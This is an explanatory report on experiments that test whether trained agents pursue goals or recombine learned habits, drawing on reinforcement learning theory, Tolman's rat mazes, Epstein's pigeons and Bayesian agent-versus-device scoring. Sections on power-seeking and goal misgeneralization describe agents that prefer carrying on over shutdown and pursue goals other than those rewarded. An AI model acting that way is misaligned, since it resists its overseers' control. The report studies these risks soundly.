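# Withheld-affordance experiments: testing whether a trained agent pursues a goal or recombines learned skills

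## What a withheld-affordance experiment is

In a withheld-affordance experiment, the experimenter trains an artificial agent from scratch in an environment where one affordance is never available, then makes it available and records what the agent does. An affordance is an action the environment makes possible, such as going through a door, pushing a box or placing a stone on water.

There are two ways to predict the result. One, goal attribution, is to assume that the agent selects whatever brings about a stated outcome, so an agent that has always walked to a green square should take a new shortcut to it. The other, data-similarity prediction, is to start from what the agent did in the most similar training situations, which suggests that it will walk the way it always has. The two predictions mostly match in familiar situations, because training has made the agent good at reaching the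 square, but they can differ once the shortcut opens.

The better method may depend on the agent. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) compared human predictors with an automatic method, ROTE, in a block-moving task called Construction. The humans did better at predicting goal-directed behaviour and ROTE did better at predicting repetitive routines, though that distinction did not explain all the differences in accuracy.

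A withheld-affordance experiment tests which of two predictions, both written down beforehand, comes closer to what the agent does. Whether the agent "really" has a goal is harder to determine. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively.

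### Rewards, policies and gridworlds

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's weights (the tunable numbers in its neural network) so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The result is a policy, the learned rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes and sometimes remembers. The notation π(a | s) means the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s.

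Researchers usually model the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. An optimal policy is one that achieves the highest expected total of discounted reward.

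A gridworld is about the simplest useful example. In Arghal and colleagues' version, the states are the squares of an n × n grid, the actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves the agent in place. The agent sees the whole grid. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a survival game for research. Its map is 64 by 64 squares, and the player sees only the 9 by 7 area around it. The player has 17 actions. It earns one point the first time in an episode that it unlocks each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses a tenth of a point for every health point it gains or loses.

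A model-free agent stores values or action tendencies without an explicit model of what its actions cause, whereas a model-based agent learns such a model and uses it to plan.

### The dispute over goals

People who study AI risk care about this because it affects how well they can predict an agent's behavior. If a trained agent pursues a goal, someone who knows the goal can predict what it will do in untested situations, including dangerous ones. If the agent instead has a stock of habits, such predictions are much weaker.

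In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) formalize the view that trained agents pursue goals. They assume that an agent learns a goal during training, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one its trainers used. The "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in training were the best available. Their example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end both belong to the set. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

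Their theorem builds on *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022). It concerns an agent that can either shut down or carry on in a situation unlike any in training. For any goal under which shutting down is best, we can create another goal by swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent could revisit repeatedly. The new goal fits the training record equally well because neither state occurred in training. Under the new goal, carrying on is best because the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly instead of once. With n such revisitable states, carrying on is better under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals for which one option is better than the other. When n is 9, that is at least nine in ten.

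The conclusion depends heavily on its premises, which Krakovna and Kramar list: the agent learns a goal, training picks that goal at random from the compatible set, rewards are never negative, the discount factor is high, and the agent cannot reach any training state from the new situation.

Alex Turner, co-author of the earlier theorem, accepted the deduction in a public exchange with Krakovna but rejected the premises. His counterexample was a network that steers a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five corner. The vast majority of goals in that network's compatible set have nothing to do with cheese or the top-right corner in new mazes. One of them rewards only the bottom-left square. In new mazes, the network headed for the top-right and searched for cheese more strongly once there, and a goal drawn at random from the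 set would almost never produce that behavior. Turner said he had predicted this pattern from the idea that a network acquires motivations tied to whatever usually accompanied reward. He also complained that an observer can nearly always find some reward function that fits after the fact.

Krakovna agreed that the compatible set does not predict behaviour in general. She made the narrower claim that a tendency to seek power should still appear, because power serves most of the goals in the set. But *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that in many situations no option ranks above the others in power, so the tendency cannot be used to predict behaviour in those situations.

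A later essay, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describes three kinds of agent that could earn the same top reward in a simplified model of training, so high reward alone does not distinguish them. One seeks reward, one scores well in order to gain influence for some long-term aim, and one has a patchwork of motives and habits tied to particular contexts. According to the essay, the variety of training is a key factor in which kind emerges. The patchwork agent does badly in each new training environment for which it has no habit, so varied training favours general aims, while training with only a handful of reward schemes might leave the patchwork in place.

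For a test to be fair, the experimenter must therefore name the goal before anyone sees the behaviour and know exactly how the test situation differs from training.

### The procedure

1. Choose the affordance. It must serve the supposed goal, and the two explanations must predict different actions once it appears.
2. Verify that it never occurs in training. The experimenter logs every training step and counts the times the agent used the affordance or saw it in use. The count has to be zero, including during random exploration and in randomly generated levels. An agent that starts from pretrained weights will rarely pass, since few people can search everything that shaped those weights.
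3. Train to convergence, the point where more training no longer improves performance. An agent that still wanders about in familiar mazes will wander in the altered one too, and that supports neither explanation.
4. Write both predictions down. The goal prediction names the outcome and what the agent is supposed to expect of the new option. The data-similarity prediction names its measure of similarity. Ideally each assigns a probability to every action, which allows a formal score later.
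5. Introduce the affordance and change nothing else.
6. Measure behaviour before any further learning. This is a zero-shot test: the weights stay frozen after the change. An agent with a memory can still adapt within an episode, so its first encounter with the affordance needs a record of its own.

The experimenter then repeats the whole sequence from a fresh random start. Each complete run, called a training seed, counts as one unit of evidence about the training method.

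The outcome has to be named because the mathematics leaves it open. Strictly, standing on a square while a door is open is a different state from standing on the same square while the door is shut. If training never included an open door, the training-compatible set doesn't constrain what the agent wants once the door opens, and some member of the set rewards standing still. Attributing a goal to the agent yields a prediction only if someone specifies a goal that covers the new state, such as being on the green square whether the door is open or shut.

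### Fourteen steps or six

For example, an agent might start six squares west of its goal, with a wall between them. The only gap in the wall is four rows to the north, so the route it practises in training is four squares north, six east and four south, 14 steps in all. After training, the experimenter opens a door in the wall on the direct line, which shortens the route to 6 steps.

A planner that expects the door to work compares the two routes. If arrival is worth 1 and γ is 0.95, the old route is worth 0.95¹⁴, about 0.49, and the new one 0.95⁶, about 0.74, so the planner goes east. If γ were 1 and steps carried no penalty, both routes would be worth the same, and even a perfect planner would have no reason to switch. The goal prediction therefore has to include a preference for arriving sooner.

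A nearest-neighbour imitator finds the stored training situation most similar to the present one and repeats the action it took there. If similarity is measured over the whole map, the closest match to the start square with the door open is the start square with the door shut, where the agent began its 14-step detour north. But if the measure covers only the few squares around the agent, and the training mazes had open doorways in other places, the closest match near the door may be a moment when the agent stepped through a doorway towards the goal. The agent could then take the 6-step route through the door by skill recombination, which means solving a new task by joining behaviours learned separately in training, without working out the consequences of the new option. Taking the short route therefore favours the goal explanation only if the written data-similarity prediction was that the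 agent would go north.

A novelty seeker goes to the door because the door has changed, and its first three steps match the planner's. After that it might continue to the goal, stay in the doorway or walk back and forth through it. To distinguish the novelty seeker from the planner, a full design includes a decoy condition, in which an equally new door leads nowhere useful.

This assumes that the planner expects the door to work. Let p be the probability it gives to getting through. If the door turns out to be solid, the agent takes two steps to reach it, one to bump into it and 12 to go round by the gap, for a total of 15. A planner that minimises the expected number of steps tries the door when 6p + 15(1 − p) < 14, or when p is above 1/9 (about 11 per cent). If the door is instead at the end of a short dead-end corridor, the agent must return to the start after a failed try, which raises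 the total for a failure to 19 steps and the threshold to 5/13 (about 38 per cent). An agent that gives the door a 20 per cent chance should therefore try it in the open layout but not in the corridor, even though its goal is the same in both.

### Three kinds of withholding

What the agent has reason to expect depends on how the experimenter withheld the affordance.

In a blocked-passage experiment, a wall or shut door blocks the way throughout training and is removed at test. The agent has crossed open floor thousands of times, and if the opening looks like floor, that experience is relevant, so a high p is reasonable. A high p is less reasonable if the agent cannot see the opening from where it makes its choice, as could easily happen with Crafter's 9-by-7 view, or if it trained in one fixed maze and learned to navigate by location instead of appearance.

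Changing the rule for a familiar object is nearly the reverse of withholding an affordance. Suppose lava killed the agent on contact throughout training, and the experimenter then makes it harmless without changing its colour. Until the agent first steps on the lava, its observations are the same as they would have been in training, and everything it has learned is a reason not to take that step. A perfect planner and an imitator would both walk around the lava, so the test cannot distinguish them. The test becomes informative only if the agent gets some sign of the change, such as seeing a creature cross unharmed, and then it is partly a test of learning from that sign.

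An agent has no direct experience for or against a new object or action. Training never shaped the network's response to a tool of unfamiliar shape, so what the agent does with one may be close to arbitrary. New actions pose a further problem because a network's list of possible outputs normally stays fixed. An experimenter can withhold an action by making it do nothing during training, just as trying to make a tool without the materials has no effect in Crafter. But the agent then has every chance to learn that the action is useless, and switching it on later amounts to changing a familiar rule. Barring the agent from selecting the action avoids this, but then training never directly adjusts that output, and how often the agent picks it at test may reflect little more than the network's random initial weights.

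### Why refusal is weak evidence

If the agent ignores the door and walks its 14 steps, it could be acting out of habit, or it could be pursuing a goal but expecting the door to be solid.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove a general version of this point for an agent that maximises a known quantity and whose internal model matches its training environment exactly. In their example, a medical AI knows the precise effects of two treatments, then meets patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed at one value. They construct two internal models that agree on every observation from training. Under one model, the expected score is 0.2 for the first treatment and 0.8 for the second. Under the other, it is 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second. An observer who knows the AI's goal and its whole training record therefore still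 cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

They also derive a condition under which an observer can rule out an action, which is that an expression computed from training behaviour must be greater than zero. The more common the new circumstance was in training, the easier this condition is to satisfy. A withheld affordance is the extreme case. As the training frequency of the new circumstance falls to zero, the expression falls to −1, and training behaviour rules out nothing. The goal prediction therefore always depends on an added assumption about what the agent expects, and a failed prediction may mean only that this assumption was wrong.

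A standard textbook maze by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto shows that an agent can plan towards a goal and still miss a new shortcut to it. Towards Data Science's *Reinforcement Learning* recounts the result. The shortcut opens after 3,000 time steps, but an agent called Dyna-Q, which plans with a learned model, keeps following its old path because its stored experience doesn't include the shortcut. A variant called Dyna-Q+, which gets a bonus for trying actions it hasn't tried in a long time, gradually finds the better route. Both agents kept learning after the change, so this was not a zero-shot test.

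*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) builds this allowance into its measure. It divides how far an agent's performance exceeds random behaviour by how far it would exceed random behaviour if the agent made full use of its capabilities. An agent that cannot recognise an open door but takes the best route it knows scores 1, which means full goal-directedness. The paper estimates each capability by testing it separately on a smaller task. An experimenter can test door recognition in the same way, by placing the frozen agent directly in front of an opened door in another room, with the goal just behind it, and seeing whether it walks through. If it does but still takes 14 steps in the original maze, an inability to recognise open doors is a weak explanation for the longer route, and that route becomes some evidence that the agent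 is not pursuing the goal.

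## Rats that met a new path and pigeons that combined trained skills

Psychologists ran tests of this kind on rats in the 1940s. Stimulus-response theorists held that a rat in a maze learns which movement to make at each point, while Edward Tolman held that it learns where the food is. Both theories predict the same behaviour on a route the rat has practised.

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, addressed a flaw in Tolman's earlier work. Saying that a rat "expects food at this place" had amounted to saying that a hungry rat will run down the path it has practised, which did not distinguish an expectation from a habit. Under their new definition, a rat expects food at a place if it takes the path that points straight at the food when the practised path is blocked and several others are open, a test that a rat with only a habit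 should fail.

### The sunburst maze

In training, each of 56 female rats crossed a round table three feet wide, entered a walled alley on the far side, turned left, right and right again, and ran down a five-foot path to the food. The only light in the room was a 5-watt lamp six inches behind the food box. By the end of the fourth day each rat had made five complete runs.

On the fifth day Tolman and colleagues blocked the alley, removed the food and the rest of the route, and set 18 new arms around the table at ten-degree intervals. Twelve of the arms were six feet long. The six furthest to the left were only two feet long because the room was too small, and choices of these were not counted. They closed the old route because they thought earlier experiments, which had left it open, mainly tested whether a running rat noticed the new path.

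A rat that had learned only to run straight ahead from the table should have taken arm 9 or arm 10, the two closest to the blocked alley. A rat heading for the food should have taken arm 6, which ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. Three rats made no choice within six minutes. Nineteen of the other 53 (36 per cent) ran to the end of arm 6, compared with the four or five expected if they had chosen at random among the 12 long arms. Nine per cent chose arm 9 or arm 10.

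The rats took three and a half minutes on average to make these choices. Before choosing, every rat went round the edge of the table and tried more than one other arm.

The best-known objection is that the rats may simply have run towards the lamp, as they had on the last stretch in training, because it was still shining near the end of arm 6. Tolman and colleagues answered that the rats had faced the lamp head-on in training, whereas a rat on arm 6 saw it 50 degrees to one side. If rats treated those two views as alike, arms 5 and 7 (40 and 60 degrees) should have been popular too, but only five rats chose either. This answer also creates a problem for their own theory. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022) explains that arms 5 and 7 pointed almost at the food, so rats choosing by direction should often have chosen them too. Either the rats could distinguish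 identical-looking arms ten degrees apart, or the peak at arm 6 was partly luck.

### The replications

The replications make it more likely that luck, or some unrecorded feature of the room, explains Tolman's result. Gentry, Brown and Kaplan copied the maze and the procedure in 1947, except that all 18 arms were full length. According to Kim, none of their rats chose arm 6, and 37.5 per cent chose arm 9 or 10. Tolman and colleagues had supposed that the rats that missed the shortcut needed more training, so Gentry's team gave another group nine extra runs, but again no rat took arm 6. Moving the lamp or using a brighter bulb did not help either, which counts against the idea that rats in this maze just run to the light.

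A year later Gentry, Brown and Lee trained 80 rats in a maze with eight choice points until they averaged about one wrong turn every three runs, so they clearly knew the route. When the experimenters blocked the route, 52.5 per cent of the rats took one of the two arms nearest the old path, which led away from the food, and 5 per cent took the arm that led towards it.

Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, pooled 47 experiments from 13 published studies, including Tolman's original. Subjects preferred the shortcut at above-chance rates in 17 per cent of the experiments and an arm next to the old route in 32 per cent. They had no clear preference in 26 per cent. Some of the successes are weak evidence. One comes from four blind rats, and another disappeared when the same researcher repeated the experiment. Tolman's result is an outlier, and Duvelle and Grieves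 found no single feature of his experiment that explains it.

A rat that takes a neighbouring arm may be acting out of habit, but it may also want the food and hope to rejoin its old route beyond the block. Duvelle and Grieves found that rats did not choose the neighbouring arm more likely to meet the old route any more often than the other one. They also cite a result that is hard to explain as habit: untrained rats leaned towards the same arms as long as the training path was still in place. Some of the apparent habit therefore comes from the layout of the maze, and measuring how much requires an untrained control group.

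Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, put 60 people into a virtual copy of the maze and told them to find a packet of crisps. After seven runs along the training route, each person faced the blocked alley and the 18 new corridors. The median choice fell between corridors 6 and 7 when a light stayed beside the goal throughout, but was corridor 9, next to the old route, when the lighting was even. When the experimenters moved the light to the other side for the test, people did not follow it, and their choices again centred on corridor 9.

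Everyone then went back to the training maze and pointed to where they thought the packet was. The group without a light missed by 32 degrees on average, about the same as the group with one, and most people could draw a fairly accurate plan of the maze. Wilson and Wilson suspect that people worked out the plan only when asked for it, since the quality of the drawings was unrelated to the choice of corridor. These people had a goal, because the experimenters had told them to find the packet of crisps, yet most of them failed to take the direct path. A rat's failure on the shortcut test is therefore weak evidence about whether it was after the food.

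In *Cognitive maps and spatial inference in animals* (Dudchenko and Grieves, 2013), eight rats made 110 training runs through a chain of four square boxes joined by alleys. The experimenters then blocked the usual way and opened three new routes, one of which led directly to the food, but the rats did not favour it. They failed again after more training on platforms that were visible from one another. In a third experiment, with 11 new rats, some took the shortcut, but only those that had already explored it without reward. If the experimenters had not kept track of that visit, those rats would have appeared to infer a new route. Verifying that an affordance was withheld therefore requires counting every visit, rewarded or not.

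Successful shortcuts have a similar problem. Bennett (1996), in *Do animals have cognitive maps?*, argued that no animal had conclusively shown a map of this kind, because each novel shortcut had simpler explanations. Bouchekioua and Blaisdell (2021), in *Spatial inference without a cognitive map*, offer one such explanation, a model in which an animal tracks its own movements, links what it has learned by association, and finds new detours and shortcuts without a map. Most of this literature is about maps, though, and an animal can want food at a certain place without having one, so the failed replications are much stronger evidence against the animals having a map than against their having a goal.

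### The pigeons and the banana

The researchers in the rat experiments controlled a few days of an animal's life, while Robert Epstein and his colleagues at Harvard tried to control everything relevant to one problem.

Wolfgang Köhler reported in 1917 that a chimpanzee, after failing to reach a hanging banana by jumping, paced for several minutes, then suddenly moved a crate towards it, sprang up and tore the banana down. Köhler's followers called this insight because the solution came all at once, without visible trial and error. Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984) adapted the problem in *'Insight' in the pigeon*. They suspected that the animal must first have learned to push objects towards targets and to climb on objects to reach others. Pigeons normally do neither, so the experimenters could control which birds learned each skill.

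The full training had three parts. Each bird learned to push a small cardboard box towards a green spot, which appeared at random places along the base of the chamber wall, and learned not to push when the spot was absent. The banana never appeared in the pushing sessions. Separately, the bird learned to climb onto a box that was fixed in place and peck a toy banana hanging above it. Finally, the experimenters left the bird alone with the banana out of reach until the bird stopped jumping and flying at it.

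For the test they hung the banana 41 cm above the floor and put the box somewhere else in the chamber. There was no green spot. The eleven birds had five different training histories:

| Training | Birds | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 4 | All four solved it. One took 24 minutes, most of them under very bright film lights |
| Pushing to the spot, climbing and pecking, but still free to jump and fly at the banana | 1 | Jumped and flew at the banana for several minutes, then solved it after about 7 minutes |
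| Pecking without climbing | 2 | Stretched towards the banana and gave up, although the box was already under it |
| Climbing and pecking without pushing | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| Climbing, pecking and aimless pushing | 2 | Pushed the box all over the floor. One climbed and pecked after more than 14 minutes, when the box was in the right place |

The first three birds with the full training behaved much like Köhler's chimpanzee. They looked back and forth between the banana and the box, then rather suddenly began to push the box towards the banana, correcting its direction as they went. They stopped pushing once the box was under the banana, climbed onto it and pecked the banana.

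Epstein and colleagues explained this without assuming that the bird had a plan. At first the banana and the box each prompted their own behaviour, and the two competed, which looked like puzzlement. The bird soon stopped trying to reach the banana because that had never worked. It was then facing the box, the situation in which it had learned to push. Once the box happened to be under the banana, the bird saw the scene in which it had learned to climb. They called this last step automatic chaining, because the bird's own action creates the cue for its next one. The bird that had pushed the box aimlessly before reaching the banana fits this step well, since it climbed once the box was in place without having steered it there.

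In this report's terms, the explanation is skill recombination. Epstein (1987), in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, later extended the experiment with a single bird that had also learned to open a door. When the box was behind the door and the banana was out of reach, the bird quickly combined all four behaviours.

Every row of the table is compatible with insight, because insight also requires the component skills. A bird that has never pushed a box to a target is unlikely to think of doing so. We still need to explain why the trained birds pushed the box *towards the banana*, when they had only earned food by pushing it towards a green spot. Epstein and colleagues conceded that the reason was "unclear". Their best suggestion was that the birds treated the banana like the spot because both had come to matter to them. Birds that had learned to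 push but had never pecked the banana did not push towards it, and they began to do so once they had learned to peck it.

That finding fits the rival explanation just as well, because a bird with no interest in the banana has no reason to fetch a box for it. Experimenters could distinguish the two explanations with a decoy, such as something the bird has learned to peck, placed behind a wire screen at floor level where a box is no use. A bird that pushes boxes towards whatever matters to it should push the box up to the screen, while a bird that understands what the box is for should leave it alone.

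The study does show how much an animal's past limits what anyone can conclude from its clever behavior. In a film of the test alone, a fully trained pigeon looks insightful and one that pushes aimlessly looks stupid, but the visible difference comes from a few weeks of training. Epstein and colleagues could say only that chimpanzees and children had *probably* had similar experiences. Tolman's rats had also been trained before they reached the sunburst maze. They had spent 18 days in another maze, where success probably depended on learning a sequence of turns. Duvelle and Grieves think this may have made the rats readier to repeat learned sequences, or perhaps just calmer about exploring, but nobody can now tell which.

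Field studies can avoid this problem only by tracking animals from very early in life. *Taking shortcuts in the study of cognitive maps* (Miller, 2021) describes work by Harten and colleagues, who tracked fruit bats from their first flight and saw them take novel shortcuts. The complete flight records let the researchers check that a route was new, but Kim points out that the bats may still have steered by an unidentified landmark.

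### Changing the value of the food

The standard behavioural test for goals in animal psychology is outcome devaluation, which involves no new paths or tools. *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2017) describes the experiment by Adams and Dickinson (1981) that became the model for this test. Rats learned to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters paired the food with a mild toxin until the rats no longer wanted to eat it. When the rats returned to the lever, they were reluctant to press it.

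If pressing were a pure habit, the rats should have kept pressing, because food would have strengthened the link between seeing the lever and pressing it without teaching them that pressing produces food. Putting the rats off the food would then not weaken that link. A goal-directed rat expects a particular food from pressing and stops when it no longer wants that food. The poisoning happened away from the lever, so the rats had no chance to learn that pressing leads to illness.

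A rat that has been ill might press less because it is less active. Colwill and Rescorla controlled for this in 1985 by teaching each rat two actions, pressing a lever and pulling a chain, one for sugar solution and the other for food pellets. After they used a toxin to put the rats off one of the foods, the rats cut back on the action that used to earn it and kept up the other. Balleine and Dickinson later got a similar result without a toxin, by letting rats eat their fill of one food for an hour and then offering both levers. Neither lever delivered anything during that test, so the rats could not relearn what pressing was worth, just as an agent with frozen weights cannot learn during a test.

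The test can also give false negatives, because a rat that keeps pressing may not yet have found out that it dislikes the food. Blaisdell notes that the animal usually has to taste the spoiled food again before its behaviour changes, and that Adams's first attempts failed because the rats had not done so.

A devaluation test changes the value of the outcome but not the means of reaching it, and a shortcut test does the reverse. A rat at the lever already knows what the lever does, so the test measures only whether the food's value affects its choice. A rat in the sunburst maze can misjudge a new arm while still wanting the food, and an animal that passes the devaluation test may be unable to find a new way to its goal. An agent could therefore easily pass one test and fail the other.

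Devaluation is hard to apply to an artificial agent with frozen weights. If the experimenter makes the green square worthless, a model-free policy that receives no information about current rewards cannot react, so the agent will keep walking there until further training changes the policy. A planner that looks up the value of each outcome before it moves can change course on the first step. Opening a shortcut makes a change that both kinds of agent may be able to see. Researchers have since built a version of the sunburst maze for artificial agents.

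## Scoring a goal explanation against a habit explanation in a gridworld

Tolman could score each rat's test by the one arm it chose. An artificial agent can make dozens of moves on one route, and a goal explanation and a habit explanation will each predict some of them correctly. The experimenter therefore needs a rule for deciding which explanation predicts the moves better overall.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) offers a rule for comparing the two explanations. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some things by physics and others by beliefs and desires. Physics is the easier way to predict a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola. For AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go at a high level without searching ahead, a mechanical description would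 be a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

They call a system a "device" when an observer describes it by a mapping from context to action, such as "turn when there is a wall in front". They call it an "agent" when the observer describes it by the function it optimises, such as getting to the red balloon quickly. Both words refer to how the observer describes the system, so a network that only reacts to its inputs can still count as an agent.

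Orseau and colleagues give each description a probability of one half before they look at any moves, then apply Bayes' rule. If the agent description gives the observed moves a probability of G, and the device description gives them a probability of D, then

P(agent | moves) = G / (G + D)

### The two likelihoods

The test world is a small grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) in fixed places. A triangle moves up, down, left or right. Orseau and colleagues steered it themselves, so their results show how the scoring works but not what a trained agent learns.

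The agent description has four candidate goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, the observer works out the best moves from every square, then assumes that the triangle takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and otherwise slips. Nobody knows ε in advance, so the formula averages over all values from 0 to 1. For one goal, the probability of the whole series of moves is

L(goal) = 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, k) × ∏ 1/b × ∏ 1/(4 − b)

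T is the number of moves, k is how many of them were best moves for that goal, and C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of T. At a step with b best moves, the triangle's move contributes a factor of 1/b if it was one of them and 1/(4 − b) if it wasn't. G is the average of L over the four goals.

The device description ignores both goals and position. It uses only the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which may be a wall, an empty square or one of the four colours. Four last moves and six kinds of cell make 24 contexts. A strict device has one fixed move for each context, which allows 4²⁴ (about 10¹⁴) different devices. Orseau and colleagues allow for slips here too, by averaging over every possible set of move probabilities in each context. The result is

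D = ∏ [3! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! / (n + 3)!]

with one factor for each context. Here n is the number of visits to the context, and n₁ to n₄ are the numbers of times the triangle went up, down, left and right there.

Both formulas are easier to follow one move at a time. If the triangle has made a certain move m times in n visits to a context, the device description gives that move a probability of (m + 1)/(n + 4) on the next visit. If k of the triangle's T moves so far were the best move for a goal, and each step has only one best move, the agent description for that goal gives the best move on the next step a probability of (k + 1)/(T + 2).

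### Six moves in old and new contexts

Suppose the triangle makes six moves, each the only best move towards the magenta balloon. The description with magenta as the goal gives these moves probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/7, which multiply to 1/7. Magenta is one of four equally weighted goals, so it contributes 1/28 to G. The other three goals can only add to this, so G is at least 1/28.

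D depends on where the moves happen. If the triangle walks straight down an empty corridor, all six moves fall in the same context (empty cell ahead, last move to the right). The probability under the device description then rises with each move, from 1/4 to 2/5, 3/6, 4/7, 5/8 and 6/9, and the product is 1/84. If the six moves instead fall in six new contexts, there are no earlier moves in those contexts to raise the probabilities, so each move has a probability of 1/4 and the product is 1/4096.

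In the corridor, the odds therefore favour the agent description by at least 3 to 1, a probability of at least 75 per cent. In the six new contexts, where the triangle's moves were equally good, the odds are at least 146 to 1, a probability of more than 99 per cent.

The contrast is greater after training. Suppose the triangle has been in the corridor context 1,000 times and made the best move every time, and its record has ruled out the other three balloons. The device description now gives six more best moves in the corridor a joint probability of about 0.98, and the agent description gives them about 0.99, so these moves barely help distinguish the two descriptions. The device description still gives the best moves in six new contexts a joint probability of 1/4096, so those moves would favor the agent description by about 4,000 to 1. The test therefore has to put the agent in a new situation.

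However, the figure of 4,000 to 1 overstates the case for the goal explanation. The device description gives only guesses in the new contexts, so any explanation that predicts correctly there will easily beat it. A habit explanation would usually predict that an agent will do in a new situation what it did in a similar old one, and that would be harder to beat.

### The trajectories

Orseau and colleagues scored these six trajectories using the negative natural logarithms of D and G. Lower scores are better, and each difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

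| Trajectory | Device score | Agent score | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Follows walls, turning when it faces one | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 |
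| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The triangle that changed its destination counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues used a version of the agent description that lets the goal change. With a fixed goal, the agent description scored 92.14 and would have lost the comparison.

The device description has a probability of 92 per cent for the random walk, but it is still a bad explanation. Giving every move a probability of 1/4 would have scored 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either explanation scored. One of two bad explanations will nearly always score better than the other, so the experimenter should also score pure chance.

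The device description also contained much less information than the agent description, which included the triangle's position and a map. In a maze that never changes, a habit such as "at this square, go left" could perfectly reproduce the direct route to the magenta balloon, so the result for that route is weak evidence against habits in general.

### A stronger habit explanation

According to Orseau and colleagues, any model that gives probabilities to actions can replace the device. For a withheld-affordance experiment, the obvious choice is a data-similarity predictor fitted to the training record. This can be the nearest-neighbour imitator or a behavioural clone, a second neural network that learns to reproduce the agent's recorded moves from the agent's observations. The experimenter freezes the predictor before the test.

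The habit explanation can be made too strong. Orseau and colleagues consider the extreme case, which includes every device a computer program could implement and gives more weight to shorter programs. Some of those programs contain a planner, so the device description can imitate any agent description by adding a fixed length of planning code. They suggest penalising computing time as well. This can make everything look like an agent, in which case they would handicap the agent description too.

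A behavioural clone with the same design as the original network may react to an opened door as the original does, whatever the reason for that reaction. An accurate clone is therefore weak evidence for habit unless the experimenter has limited what it can compute, for example by giving it only the few squares around the agent as input.

The choice of rival explanation matters in later measures too. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) note that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds, and propose a measure that is easier to compute. It measures how much more likely a policy is to arise from choosing a reward function at random and nearly maximising it than from choosing a policy at random. A habit learned through reward would also look very different from a random policy, so a high score would not rule out habit.

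### Scoring predictions made in advance

After the test, the experimenter scores the probabilities that each predictor gave beforehand. A predictor's log score is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the moves the agent then made. The predictor with the score closest to zero wins. The log score is the quantity in the table above with the sign reversed. The difference between two log scores is the logarithm of the odds that Bayes' rule gives when both explanations start equally likely.

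The agent's practised route to the green square starts north, and the experimenter has just opened a door to the east. Suppose that, for the first move, the goal predictor assigns east a probability of 0.85, the nearest-neighbour predictor assigns north 0.85, and both assign 0.05 to each of the other moves. If the agent goes east, the goal predictor scores −0.16 and the nearest-neighbour predictor scores −3.00, so the odds are 17 to 1 in favour of the goal explanation. If it goes north, the odds are 17 to 1 in favour of the habit explanation. If it goes south, both predictors score −3.00, which is worse than the −1.39 for guessing at random.

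A nearest-neighbour predictor that gave north a probability of 1 would score minus infinity as soon as the agent did anything else, so it has to leave some probability for the other moves. The experimenter can estimate how much to leave from familiar mazes held back when fitting the predictor.

The goal predictor needs a realistic rate of slips for the same reason. Orseau and colleagues assume one rate for the whole route. But Arghal and colleagues found that their language-model agent's moves became steadily less accurate with distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps, and were also less accurate on larger grids and grids with more obstacles. A goal predictor with a single slip rate would underestimate slips far from the goal, and might score worse than the habit predictor for that reason alone.

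Log scores can also exaggerate the evidence about a training method. An agent that has turned east will probably keep going east, so its next five moves may add little evidence about why it turned. It makes sense to add up the scores within each training seed and then check whether the same predictor scores better in most seeds.

### Skilled agents that pursued something else

In the best-known experiments on this question, trained agents seemed to pursue the wrong goal when their environment changed. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) define "goal misgeneralization" as an agent keeping its skills in a new situation but using them for something other than what its trainers rewarded. They trained agents by reinforcement learning on randomly generated game levels, then tested them without further training.

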